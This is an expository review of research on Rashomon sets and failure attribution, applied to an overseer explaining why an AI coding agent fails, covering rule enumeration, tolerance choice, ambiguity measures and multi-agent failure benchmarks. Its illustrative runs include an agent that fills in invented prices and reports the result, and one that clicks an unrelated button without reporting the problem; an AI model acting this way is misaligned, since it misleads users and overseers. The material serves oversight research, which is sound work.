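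On 22 datasets where the complete list of trees was known, PRAXIS recovered at least 98% of the trees on average, and it recovered every tree on most of the datasets. The trees it misses have early questions that look poor until the right later questions follow. Such trees could describe a failure that needs an unusual combination of conditions.

Widening the tolerance is a quick way to look for explanations that a search has missed. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ArborEnum* with a related program that had found only 94.5% of the trees on its worst dataset. Raising the tolerance, ε, from 3% to 3.75% recovered the rest and took about two extra minutes, while an exact search took 27 hours.

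### Rule sets, targeted searches and refitting

A rule set predicts failure whenever any of its rules holds, as LeBet's monitor does. In *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024) search for good rule sets by adding one rule at a time. Adding a rule never removes a flag from a run, so the number of false alarms never falls. Once the false alarms and the penalty for size together exceed the limit, the program can discard that rule set and every larger one built from it.

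Rule sets are harder to list than trees because trees have more structure, which gives a search program more shortcuts. When there are too many rule sets to list, Ciaperoni and colleagues divide the possibilities at random into small cells and list everything in one cell. This gives a nearly uniform sample and an estimate of the total number.

*When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) warns that existing methods for rule-based models slow down badly as the tolerance and the number of candidate rules grow. LeBet's 5,356 predicates make more than 14 million pairs, so listing every rival to its monitor is probably impractical. Researchers usually shorten the list of candidates by dropping any rule that covers too few cases. A minimum of ten runs would exclude any rule about long single-file repairs, because the constructed record has only six such runs.

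An overseer with one specific question may not need a list of explanations. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, use an optimizer to find the near-best model with the highest or lowest value of a chosen property. They applied it to fairness and found that models within 1% of the best training accuracy ranged from highly favourable to significantly unfavourable to a protected group. An overseer could use the same method to find the near-best failure models that predict the most and the fewest failures on next month's tasks. For the 100 long single-file repairs, those models would predict 100 failures and zero failures.

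The simplest fallback is to refit a model many times with different random seeds, samples or features and keep every result that is nearly as good as the best. This works for any kind of model, but it can miss most of the good ones. In 46 seconds on a standard test problem, Xin and colleagues found about 100 million good decision trees with TreeFARMS, while a method that samples trees at random found only 488 distinct trees. Methods that refit trees on parts of the data found about 20,000, and most of the trees from all these alternatives were not good enough to keep. Heile and colleagues ran PRAXIS's quick tree-building method on resampled data for as long as PRAXIS itself had run, and on four large datasets it found none or only a small fraction of the trees that PRAXIS found.

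Which models an analyst finds also depends on what they vary during training. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 neural networks that differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the training data, or only in dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Varying the starting weights often gave fewer near-best networks than the other two methods, yet those networks disagreed more. An analyst who changed only the order of the data could therefore collect many good models and still underestimate how much good models can disagree.

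The choice of software has a similar effect. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) compared AutoGluon and H2O, two programs that build and select models automatically, on 28 datasets. AutoGluon produced larger sets of near-best models with fairly stable explanations. H2O produced smaller sets whose predictions and explanations varied more. H2O's sets may be smaller partly because memory problems forced the researchers to cap it at 20 models.

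Leaving out features is a more deliberate way to look for rivals. Without the length feature, the constructed record still supports the multi-file rule, at the same 85%. Al-Haque and Johnson's solution features and repository features were rivals of this kind. But this method would miss the "both" and "either" rules, which need both features. Finding no rivals by refitting is therefore weak evidence that none exist, though any rival it does find is as genuine as one from a complete search.

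### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance for treating two models as equally good should depend on how much their error rates could differ by chance. Many studies use a fixed figure such as 1%, regardless of sample size. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, instead calculate it from Clopper–Pearson intervals, which give the range of true error rates consistent with an observed number of errors. They count a model as equally good if its interval overlaps the best model's.

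The range of error rates that count as equally good depends heavily on the number of test cases. For one network design tested on 156 breast ultrasound images, the best model had an error of 9.6%, and models with errors up to about 21.8% counted as equally good. For the same design tested on 8,825 abdominal scans, the range was only 5.2% to about 6.2%. The range also widens when the best model's error is higher or when more confidence is required.

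In the constructed record, the best rules make 60 errors in 400 runs, and the 95% interval for their true error rate is about 12% to 19%. Another rule's interval lies entirely above that one only if the rule makes at least 92 errors, so every rule with up to 91 errors belongs in the set. This makes the tolerance almost 8 percentage points. TreeFARMS measures tolerance as a percentage of the best score, which gives about 41% for a two-leaf tree with λ at 0.02. The speed tests above used 3%, or about two errors in 400 runs. An overseer with a small record may therefore need a much larger set than those tests produced, and the search is likely to take longer.

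Lockfisch and colleagues point out that comparing intervals can miss real differences because it ignores that both rules are tested on the same runs. McNemar's test uses this fact by counting only the runs that one rule gets right and the other gets wrong. The length rule and the multi-file rule differ on 12 runs, and each is right on six of them, so the test gives no reason to prefer either. Suppose a third rule matches the length rule everywhere except on six runs, and gets all six wrong. It makes only 66 errors, far below 91, but a six-to-nil split would occur only about 3% of the time if the two rules were equally good.

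The two methods can give very different sets. For one network design on the abdominal scans, the intervals separated only two of 50 models from the best one, while McNemar's test on the test images left only 12% of the alternatives in the set. An overseer could use the intervals to set a wide tolerance for the search, then use a paired test on held-out runs to remove rules that are clearly worse. If the agent attempted each task several times, both calculations should count tasks, not runs, because repeated attempts at one task are not independent evidence about others.

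Errors in the record are another reason to widen the tolerance. Xin and colleagues prove that the set will include whatever tree becomes best after the removal of any k records, provided that

ε ≥ 2k / (n × best score)

where n is the number of records. With 400 runs and a best score of 0.19, a tolerance of about 10.6% covers the removal of any four runs. An overseer who suspects that four of the failures came from faulty tests can use this to ensure that the set includes the tree that would be best without them.

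The data give only an estimate of the set, so an overseer may also want to know which members clearly belong. *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) constructs an inner set that contains only true members and an outer set that contains all of them, at a stated level of confidence and for every tolerance at once. If the data are too weak, the inner set is empty and the outer set contains every candidate. The method relies on estimated coefficients, so it does not transfer directly to decision trees. An overseer can still report decision rules in the same two groups, those that clearly belong and those that the record cannot exclude.

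The best tolerance can also depend on what the set is for. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) uses a set of trees to decide which cases to label next. If the tolerance is too small, the trees are nearly identical and the method keeps selecting cases where only the current best tree is uncertain. In one experiment, the trees' average accuracy rose as the tolerance ε increased to 0.016, then fell. An overseer looking for rival causes has less reason to stop at that point, because a slightly less accurate rule may still identify the right cause.

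### Changing the models and the features

The choice of model class can rule out an explanation, just as a narrow tolerance can. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) lists near-best trees in which high-risk groups come before lower-risk ones, so that doctors can identify the patients in most danger after a few questions. The strictest version is a list of single questions, applied one at a time. The "either" rule fits this form. The list first picks out the long repairs, of which 79% failed, then the multi-file ones among the rest, of which 50% failed, and leaves a group in which 10% failed. The "both" rule does not fit, because a list of single questions can isolate the repairs that are both long and multi-file only by first setting aside a low-risk group. *Falling Trees* also allows branching trees, at a penalty, and these can express the "both" rule.

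Numerical features raise a similar problem. TreeFARMS, SORTeD and PRAXIS all need yes/no features, so someone must first choose where to cut a number such as lines changed. ArborEnum, a program described in the paper of the same name, considers every possible cut. It saves time by using each failed cut to rule out its neighbours. If a cut at 50 lines puts a tree ten errors over the limit, moving the cut past fewer than ten runs cannot bring the tree back within the limit. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, ArborEnum's exact version took 23 minutes, while SORTeD took 24 hours.

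Heile and colleagues found that using only a few coarse cuts can miss good trees, important features and conflicting predictions. As they added cuts, the list of features in the set usually stopped changing early, but the number of cases with conflicting predictions took longer to level off. An overseer who uses only a few cuts may therefore learn which features are in dispute but underestimate how many cases get conflicting predictions.

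Extra cuts also inflate the number of trees. Ten trees that define "long" as anything from 46 to 55 lines are all members of the set, but they are too similar to count as ten explanations. Even with yes/no features, one rule can appear several times, since a tree can express the "both" rule by splitting on length first or on files first. The size of the set is therefore a poor guide to how much its members conflict, so Woźnica and colleagues also count the distinct patterns of predictions the models make.

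### Why so many models fit

In the constructed record, the main cause is the correlation between length and number of files. They agree on 388 of the 400 runs, so only 3% of the runs can help separate the rules. More runs from the same source would help, but slowly, because long single-file repairs make up only 1.5% of the record. The overseer would need about 6,700 runs to collect 100 of them.

Noise in the outcomes makes good and bad rules harder to tell apart. Suppose chance reverses the outcome of a fraction q of runs, whatever the task. A rule whose error would otherwise be L then has an expected error of

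q + (1 − 2q)L

The expected gap between any two rules is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2q. If length were the real cause and chance played no part, all six long-only repairs would fail, all six multi-file-only repairs would succeed, and the length rule would make 12 fewer errors than the multi-file rule. If chance reversed 20% of outcomes (q = 0.2), the expected gap would be only about seven errors. Wang and colleagues describe this effect as a flattening of the differences between models that rely on different features.

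Noise can also increase the share of models that fit almost equally well by leading analysts to choose simpler models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) summarizes research by Semenova and colleagues on how this happens. Noisy outcomes make a model's measured performance more variable, which widens the gap between its results on training data and on new data. Analysts usually respond by choosing from a simpler class of models, where a larger fraction of the possible models is close to the best.

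Even when noise is low, several explanations can fit equally well. The same paper notes that the set also tends to be large when a wide gap separates the two outcomes. If every repair under 20 lines succeeds, every repair over 200 lines fails, and the record has nothing in between, a rule can put the cutoff anywhere in the gap and make no errors. A small sample adds to all these effects because it widens the range of errors that chance could explain. According to the paper, most real datasets in table form probably have large Rashomon sets, but it is easy to construct data for which the set is extremely small. An overseer has to search for other explanations to find out whether a particular record allows many or few.

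### From models of data to models of an agent

Nearly all this research concerns models of patients, customers or defendants. The search methods work unchanged for agents, because they need only a table of features and outcomes, and each row can describe an agent's run instead of a patient. The effects of correlation, noise and sample size carry over for the same reason.

Findings about neural networks trained with different seeds need more care because the networks themselves differ. Apicella and colleagues' results are a warning that the way an analyst generates models affects which ones the analyst finds, but they do not show that one fixed agent has several causes of failure.

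The larger difference is that an overseer can often reset a coding agent, run it again on the same task or a new one, and record the result as a new label, whereas a hospital cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Running an old task ten times reduces the noise by replacing a single pass or fail with an estimated failure rate. Running new tasks of a rare kind breaks the correlation. For example, 100 long single-file repairs would provide as many disputed cases of that kind as 6,700 ordinary runs.

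This helps most when each run is quick and inexpensive, the result is easy to check, and the rival rules predict clearly different outcomes. It may be impractical when a run takes a day or an expert has to judge the result. Some overseers, such as a regulator investigating an incident, may have only the logs. The developer may also have replaced the model since the failures occurred, in which case new runs would only be evidence about the replacement.

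An agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time, so randomness affects how many runs are enough. Suppose an overseer wants at least a 95% chance of learning whether most long single-file repairs fail. If the true failure rate is 90%, three independent tasks are enough, because most of them will fail about 97% of the time. If the rate is 60%, the overseer needs about 65 tasks. Repeating one task 65 times would give a precise failure rate for that task but little information about the others.

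Unrealistic tasks are harder to guard against. Long single-file repairs are rare in the record because long repairs tend to spread across files. An overseer could create more by merging the files of existing programs, but the merged files would have a size and layout that programmers seldom write. If the agent failed, the cause might be the unusual file rather than the length of the repair, which would make the failure spurious in Jodat and colleagues' sense. Genuine repairs to programs that already consist of one large file would be better evidence, if the company can find enough of them.

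## Measuring how far the explanations conflict and what they share

Before starting new runs, an overseer should find out how much the rules that fit equally well conflict, both in their predictions and in their reasons.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx, Calmon and Ustun introduced two measures of conflicting predictions in 2020. Both start from a baseline, the model the overseer would otherwise have used. *Ambiguity* is the share of cases on which at least one equally good model contradicts the baseline. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that would change if the overseer replaced the baseline with one other good model. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, write them in a form close to this:

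ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max_f 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max_f (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)]

Here f₀ is the baseline, f is any model in the Rashomon set, n is the number of cases, and 1[·] equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Discrepancy can never be larger than ambiguity, because it compares the baseline with the same rival model on every case, while ambiguity can use a different rival for each case.

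The "long", "multi-file", "both" and "either" rules tie on the record of 400 runs. With the "long" rule as the baseline, the "both" rule contradicts it on the six long single-file repairs, the "either" rule on the six short multi-file repairs, and the "multi-file" rule on all 12. Ambiguity is 12/400, or 3%. Discrepancy is also 3%, because the "multi-file" rule alone changes all 12 predictions. Using any of the other three rules as the baseline gives the same percentages.

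However, discrepancy can depend on the choice of baseline. If the search had missed the "multi-file" rule, ambiguity would still be 3%, but discrepancy would fall to 1.5%, because "both" and "either" each change only six of the baseline's predictions. Yet those two rules contradict each other on all 12 runs. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing every pair of good models instead of using a baseline. Here, the pairwise comparison would give 3% again.

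Accurate rules cannot conflict much on the record the overseer used to select them. When two yes/no predictions conflict, one is wrong, so two rules that make 60 errors each can conflict on at most 120 of the 400 runs, or 30%. This limit doesn't apply to new tasks, and on the 100 long repairs to a one-file program, both measures would be 100%.

### How 3% can hide opposite advice

All four rules predict failure for the 150 repairs that were both long and multi-file, so those runs don't add to ambiguity. But if the company acts on the "long" rule and splits each of them into short repairs that still touch several files, the "long" and "both" rules predict that the new repairs will succeed, while the "multi-file" and "either" rules predict that they will fail. Even if each original repair still counts as one task, the number of tasks on which the rules conflict rises from 12 to 162 out of 400,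 or about 41%.

So an overseer considering a fix should calculate ambiguity over the tasks the agent would face after the fix, as well as over the tasks in the record. This requires no new runs, only a guess at what the future tasks would look like.

The average size of the disagreement between two models can also be a poor guide to whether they point in opposite directions. Albini and colleagues trained forecasting models of 19 designs on 11 datasets and kept those within 5% of the lowest validation error. The average gap between two models' forecasts was only weakly related to how often one forecast rose while the other fell, with average correlations between 0.09 and 0.26. In one week's forecast of the Bitcoin price, 75 of 173 near-best models predicted a rise and 98 a fall. An overseer predicting whether an agent will get better or worse next month could face the same split, although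 price forecasts are not failure models.

### Measuring conflict between probabilities

Many failure models give a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose each of the four rules uses the failure rates in the record as its probabilities. The "long" rule then gives a long single-file repair a 79% chance of failure, because 123 of the 156 long repairs failed. The "multi-file" rule gives it an 11% chance, because 27 of the 244 single-file repairs failed. A case's *viable prediction range*, a measure from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any good model gives it. The range is 11% to 79% for a long single-file repair, but only 78% to 80% for a long multi-file repair.

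Turning probabilities into yes/no predictions can exaggerate a conflict. If one model puts the chance of failure at 49% and another at 51%, a cutoff at 50% makes them contradict each other, although they nearly agree. To avoid this, Hsu and Calmon define the *Rashomon Capacity* of a case as 2^C, where

C = max over w of [ min over q of Σ_f w_f · KL(f(x) ‖ q) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, here in bits. For any weights w on the models, q is the compromise forecast that is closest on average to the models' forecasts. The weights are then set to make that average distance as large as possible. The result is 1 if all the good models give identical probabilities. It equals the number of possible outcomes if, for each outcome, some good model gives it probability 1.

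With two outcomes, the 49% and 51% forecasts have a capacity of about 1.0002, and the long single-file repair has one of about 1.29. Two models certain of opposite outcomes would have a capacity of 2. For predictions of success or failure, the viable prediction range is easier to understand and leads to much the same conclusion. Capacity is more useful when there are three or more outcomes, such as a correct repair, a wrong repair and a run that hits its time limit.

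### How much the good models rely on each feature

An overseer can compare reasons by measuring how much each rule depends on each feature. Fisher and colleagues define *model reliance* as a model's error after scrambling a feature, divided by its ordinary error. Scrambling gives each run the feature value of another run picked at random. A reliance of 1 means that scrambling the feature leaves the error unchanged, and 2 means that it doubles the error.

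The "long" rule normally makes 60 errors. With length scrambled, it flags 39% of runs regardless of what happened in them. It is then wrong on 39% of the 250 successes and 61% of the 150 failures, an average of 189 errors, so its reliance on length is 189/60, or 3.15. The same calculation for all four rules gives:

| Rule | Reliance on length | Reliance on number of files |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 3.15 | 1 |
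| Multi-file | 1 | 3.15 |
| Both | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Either | 2.2 | 2.2 |

*Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest value in the whole Rashomon set. It runs from 1 to 3.15 for both length and the number of files. Since both ranges start at 1, for each feature there is a good rule that doesn't need it.

Every good rule needs either length or number of files, though, which can't be seen from the separate ranges. Reliance can also be measured for a group of features by scrambling them together. Scrambling length and number of files as a pair gives a reliance between 3.13 and 3.18 for every good rule. The overseer can therefore report that all the good rules depend heavily on the size of a repair, in lines or in files, and that the record does not show which of the two matters.

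Fisher and colleagues also describe a conditional version, which measures how much a model gains from a feature beyond what the other features already provide. Here that means scrambling length only among repairs of the same kind, single-file or multi-file. The "long" rule's errors then rise only from 60 to 68, a reliance of about 1.14. So even though the rule uses only length, most of what it gains from length is information that the number of files would also provide.

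A range shows only the extremes. In 2023, Donnelly, Katta, Rudin and Browne proposed the Rashomon importance distribution, which describes how importance is spread across the good models. In the table, a quarter of the rules have a reliance on length of 1, a quarter 1.9, a quarter 2.2 and a quarter 3.15. Near-copies distort these shares, just as they inflate the size of the set. Adding 96 versions of the "long" rule with slightly different cutoffs would raise the share of rules that depend on length alone from 25% to 97%, but would hardly change the range.

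### Rankings that every good model supports

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, keep only the statements about feature importance that all the good models agree on. The result is a *partial order*, a ranking that can leave two features unranked relative to each other.

They illustrate the idea with made-up data in which two features, x₁ and x₂, have exactly symmetrical effects, a third, x₃, has a smaller effect, and a fourth, x₄, has none. They trained five neural networks, all of which predicted well, and used SHAP to explain one prediction for which x₁ and x₂ had the same value, so the two features mattered equally. The explanations ranked x₂ above x₁ for four networks and below it for the other, which had the second-lowest error of the five. Averaging the five explanations gives x₂ a score of 4.65 and x₁ a score of 3.90, so an analyst who saw only the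 averages would wrongly conclude that x₂ mattered more. A standard measure of agreement between the rankings, which gave 0.87 out of 1 for both features, would seem to support that conclusion.

The partial order places x₁ and x₂ above x₃, and x₃ above x₄, but does not rank x₁ against x₂. Laberge and colleagues prove that whenever their partial order ranks one feature above another, the averaged rankings do too. An overseer who switches from the averaged rankings to the partial order therefore loses some claims but never has to reverse one.

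Five networks are a small sample of the good ones, and the agreement about x₃ might not have held with a sixth. For some kinds of model, including linear models and random forests, Laberge and colleagues can check a whole Rashomon set instead of a sample.

Requiring every model to agree can also leave very few conclusions. For the 400-run record, the "long" and "multi-file" rules rank length and number of files in opposite orders. Nor do all the rules rank length above an irrelevant feature such as the day of the week, because the "multi-file" rule ignores both. The overseer can see that all four rules depend on size only by treating length and number of files as a group.

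### Explanations of driving decisions

In practice, good models vary widely in how much they agree. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained models to identify which object in a traffic scene caused a car's action, such as a pedestrian who made it stop. They used 2,131 short scenes from real driving videos. One group contained 100 models made of decision trees, which process the car and one other object at a time. The other contained 32 graph neural networks, which process the whole scene and are much harder to interpret. All the models performed within 5% of the best in their group.

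For each scene, the researchers ranked about 40 features by their influence on each model and used Kendall's W to measure how closely the rankings agreed. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical. It averaged 0.32 for the tree models and 0.07 for the networks, so the average correlation between two models' rankings was about 0.31 for trees and 0.04 for networks. Random rankings from 32 models would give a W of about 0.03, so the networks barely agreed.

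Most of the 40 features probably have little influence, so disagreement about their order may not matter. Spieker and colleagues therefore also used Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, to check whether the models chose the same top few features. The tree models scored between 0.6 and 0.9 for the most influential features, which the researchers call reassuring. But this version of kappa assumes that a feature is as likely by chance to be in the top group as outside it, which inflates scores for short lists. For example, models that each picked one of 42 features at random would score about 0.91.

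The two statistics also differ on whether correct predictions have more consistent reasons. When the researchers counted only predictions that identified the right object, W rose to 0.40 for the tree models and 0.14 for the networks, while kappa fell for the networks. This may be because W tends to be higher with fewer rankings, and in some scenes only a few networks may have been right.

The study suggests that the tree models had more consistent reasons, but it doesn't show that readable models do in general. The two groups received different inputs, and the tree models performed more alike. The study also can't show whether conflicting explanations are equally correct. A car might stop for both a person on a crossing and a ball in the road, and the dataset has no labels showing which mattered.

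### Trees fitted to individual judges

An overseer's position is closer to that of researchers studying one existing decision-maker. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In each case, the magistrate either released the defendant on a personal bond or required a secured bond, which usually means paying money first. For each magistrate, the researchers used TreeFARMS to list every small decision tree whose score was within 1% of the best.

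The sets contained between 7 and 1,188 trees. Judge 1 had the largest set, but the sample trees shown for that judge use largely the same variables. Judge 17 had only 117 trees, yet two of them differ noticeably: one uses the defendant's age, and the other uses a medical condition instead. Manchanda and colleagues report similar differences for many other judges. A larger set can therefore contain less disagreement about reasons than a smaller one.

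They then averaged importance over many larger models and found that age was important for all 21 magistrates. This included Judge 17, even though at least one good tree for that judge does not use age. As with the five neural networks, the average hides a model that fits well but gives a different result.

An overseer can't assume a typical level of disagreement from these results. The same method, applied to the same kind of decision in one county, produced explanations with similar reasons for one judge and explanations with differing reasons for another. The overseer has to measure the conflict for each agent and each record, and measure it again whenever either changes.

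### When every good model makes the same mistake

Agreement among all the good models doesn't show that they are right. Suppose the coding agent actually fails when the code has no automated tests, and most long, multi-file repairs happen to be in untested code. If nobody recorded whether the code had tests, every good model will predict failure from the size of the repair. The measures above will then show strong agreement on the wrong cause.

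The bail study found many errors of this sort. About 18% of the decisions contradicted every good tree for that magistrate, and the share ranged from 2% to 33% across magistrates. The researchers read the records of 100 such cases and found a gap or error in the data for every one. Some forms had the wrong box ticked. In other cases the magistrate knew about charges in another county or the severity of an assault, which the dataset did not include. Some of these gaps may be harmless, so it would help to know how often correctly predicted cases have similar ones.

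Before fitting the final tree for each magistrate, Manchanda and colleagues removed the cases that no tree had predicted. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the final tree matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions. Removing those cases makes the fit look better. An overseer who did the same with AI failures would discard the ones most likely to have an unrecorded cause.

Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, offer a way to estimate how much a missing feature could change the conclusions. When the missing feature is held at any one value, the true relationship becomes a model that uses only the recorded features. The analyst judges how inaccurate these models could be on the whole dataset, then raises the error limit of the Rashomon set enough to include them. The range of a feature's importance across this wider set, with allowances for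 sampling error and for differences between groups, should contain its true importance.

They applied the method to data on 10,459 credit applicants. Every near-best tree relied on a risk score that banks often buy from outside agencies. The best tree was wrong 29% of the time, but raising the error limit to 32% admitted a model that did not depend on the score. This means a moderately informative missing feature could replace the score. In tests on four datasets with a feature deliberately hidden, the ranges contained the true importance at least 80% of the time, as promised. But the researchers supplied the correct error limit, which a real analyst would have to guess.

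The dependence on size in the 400-run record is harder to explain away. The best rule that ignores both length and number of files always predicts success, and it would qualify only if the error limit rose from 15% to 37.5%. A missing feature could still be the real cause, but it would have to be closely related to both size and failure, as untested code is in the example.

The errors that all four rules share are a good place to look for such a feature. Each rule makes 60 errors, and 54 of these are the same for all four: 30 long multi-file repairs that succeeded and 24 short single-file repairs that failed. Some of these results will be due to chance. But if most of the 24 failures involved untested code and most of the 30 successes did not, whether the code was tested would be a feature worth adding to the record.

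## Competing accounts of a single failed run

An overseer has to read the run records to learn why 24 short, single-file repairs failed when every good rule predicted success. Two people who read the same record may still blame different steps for the failure.

### One decisive step

The usual definition of the step to blame comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, the 2025 paper that introduced the Who&When benchmark. The benchmark contains 184 failed runs by 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together on real-world questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels, which identify the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made its decisive error. If correcting any one of several mistakes would have saved the run, the earliest is labelled as the decisive error, so each run has exactly one. Much later work has adopted this rule.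 In *RECAST*, for example, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to find a root cause that they call "unique by definition".

A diagnosis is easy to mark right or wrong when there is a single label. The best methods in the 2025 paper identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) raised these figures to 72.3% and 52.7% with a method that traces how later steps use the results of earlier ones.

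But the rule gives a single answer only if people agree on what counts as a mistake. Suppose a user asks a team of agents for a company's average share price in March:

1. The planning agent tells the programming agent to calculate the average with a script.
2. The programming agent writes the script and finds that it has no price data.
3. It fills in invented prices and runs the script.
4. The planning agent reports the result.

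One analyst blames step 1 because they think the team should have looked up the prices on the web before writing code. Another thinks starting with code was fine, since a script can download prices, and blames step 3 instead. Correcting either step could have led to the right answer. Blaming the earlier step doesn't resolve the dispute, because the second analyst doesn't consider step 1 a mistake.

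This run is invented, but *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar dispute between a web-first analyst and a code-first one to argue against giving each failure a single label.

Analysts who agree about every mistake in a run can still name different steps as decisive if they define "decisive" differently. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, taking into account which agent was supposed to catch errors. If one agent states a false fact and a verifier misses it two steps later, the verifier is at fault under this definition, because the run could still have been saved until then, whereas Who&When's rule assigns the fault to the agent that stated the false fact. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead looks for a failure's origin,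 the earliest deviation that led to it, and warns that this need not be the decisive step.

### How often experts disagree

Who&When's three experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. They discussed those cases until they agreed, so the published labels look equally certain. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the runs again and judged the label uncertain in 14. Nine of the 14 contained several separate attempts at the task, each with its own possible decisive error. In five, the fault lay in how the agents worked together. In one such case, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click a button that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

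GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the 15 certain cases but 7% of the uncertain ones. A low score on Who&When can therefore partly reflect doubtful labels. The uncertain runs may also have been harder to diagnose, and the size of the effect is unclear with so few cases.

In and colleagues built a benchmark, MP-Bench, that keeps the disagreements between annotators. It has 289 logs from 121 configurations of multi-agent systems. They used an interview and a trial annotation to select three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI. Each expert independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, and wrote why and what the agent should have done instead. The benchmark ranks the steps by the share of experts who blamed them.

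Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, all three blamed 16.2%, two blamed 27.8%, and only one blamed 56.1%. When In and colleagues compared the experts in pairs, one blamed a step that the other did not in up to about 60% of cases. Each expert could blame as many steps as they liked, so these figures do not mean that the experts usually disagreed about the main cause. The figures also do not show that every minority view was reasonable, because an expert may have misread a log and nobody reran the systems to check.

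Agreement looks better in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, which has 220 failed runs. Before its three annotators discussed their labels, their agreement was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A value of 0.64 means the annotators disagreed 36% as often as chance would predict. For example, if two annotators would differ by chance on which step to choose in 90% of runs, these annotators differed in about 32%. Alpha can be calculated only from runs that at least two people labelled. Chen and colleagues describe dividing the runs among the annotators in the first round, so the figures may come from only some of the runs.

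These annotators had an easier task than MP-Bench's experts. They chose one step per run, shared a definition, and could see everything each agent was shown. Who&When's logs omit much of what the agents saw, and Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of its failures cannot be reliably attributed from the agents' outputs alone. In their own benchmark, a language model identified the labelled step in 30% of runs given the full record and in 17% given only the outputs.

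An overseer can therefore prevent some disagreements by keeping complete records, and others by defining "decisive" in advance. Neither would help the two analysts of the share-price run, who disagree about how the team should have worked.

### When several answers count

MP-Bench scores a language model by how well its ranking of the steps matches the experts' ranking. This measure, nDCG, gives more credit for putting widely blamed steps near the top. Suppose three experts blamed step 8, two blamed step 3 and one blamed step 12. A model that ranks them 3, 8, 12 would score zero under a rule that accepts only step 8 as the top step, but it scores 0.92 out of 1 on the simpler version of nDCG.

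In and colleagues ran each model three times per log and ranked the steps by how often the model blamed them. On logs from a hand-built system, the best model scored 0.58 and random guessing scored 0.24. On logs from automatically assembled teams, the best model scored 0.81 and random guessing scored 0.42. They conclude that language models were capable enough at failure attribution, and had seemed bad at it because the benchmarks accepted only one answer.

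That conclusion is too strong. Better scoring and better methods probably both contributed. The scoring clearly matters, but In and colleagues also used newer models than GPT-4o, the main model in the Who&When paper. Deng and colleagues greatly improved on Who&When's first results without changing its labels.

The study is more useful for finding rival accounts of a run. Answers differed more between models than across repeated runs of the same model. Combinations of models from different companies also matched the experts better than three runs of any single model. An overseer who asks only one model, once, is likely to miss accounts that a human expert would consider reasonable.

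### The last-step shortcut

A method can agree closely with the labels without being able to diagnose failures, because the labels may follow a simple pattern. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. On three sets of failed runs, a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time.

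The last-step rule works because most of these agents failed by giving up. They handed the customer to a human or stopped before finishing, but had done nothing that made the task impossible. These runs had no decisive step in the researchers' sense, so by convention the label went to the point where the agent gave up, usually at the end. To see how often a decisive step existed, Naagarajan and Streif checked every stage of 596 failed runs for an action after which the goal could no longer be reached. They found one in only 66 runs (11.1%). When they scored only failures with a confirmed decisive step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

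A run may therefore have no decisive step or several candidates, so the assumption that it has exactly one can fail. In TRAIL, another collection of agent records, annotators marked more than one error in 81.1% of 143 runs.

This shortcut does not work on every older benchmark. On Who&When, always naming the last step is right for only 12% of the runs by hand-built systems, and always naming the first step is right for 16% of the other runs. That 12% still exceeds the 8.8% that the best method in the original paper achieved on the hand-built systems. A reported score is hard to interpret without this kind of comparison.

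### Replaying the run

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) replace the label with a test of whether the proposed correction works. Their agents do back-office tasks for a simulated online shop, such as paying compensation for late deliveries or handling product recalls. A program checks the final state of the shop's records, so no person or language model has to judge whether the agent succeeded.

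A model that acts as the diagnoser reads the whole failed run, knowing that it failed but not why. It names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the shop to its exact state before that step and carries out the new action, and the original agent then continues on its own. This happens five times. The software also runs five continuations in which the agent's original action is repeated at the same step. These serve as a placebo, since they show how often the agent would have recovered anyway. The score, called causal repair, is

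causal repair = (successes with the new action / 5) − (successes with the original action / 5)

expressed in percentage points. The test is stricter than Who&When's definition, which supposes that every later action is also correct. In ReplayRCA the agent may make another mistake after the repair.

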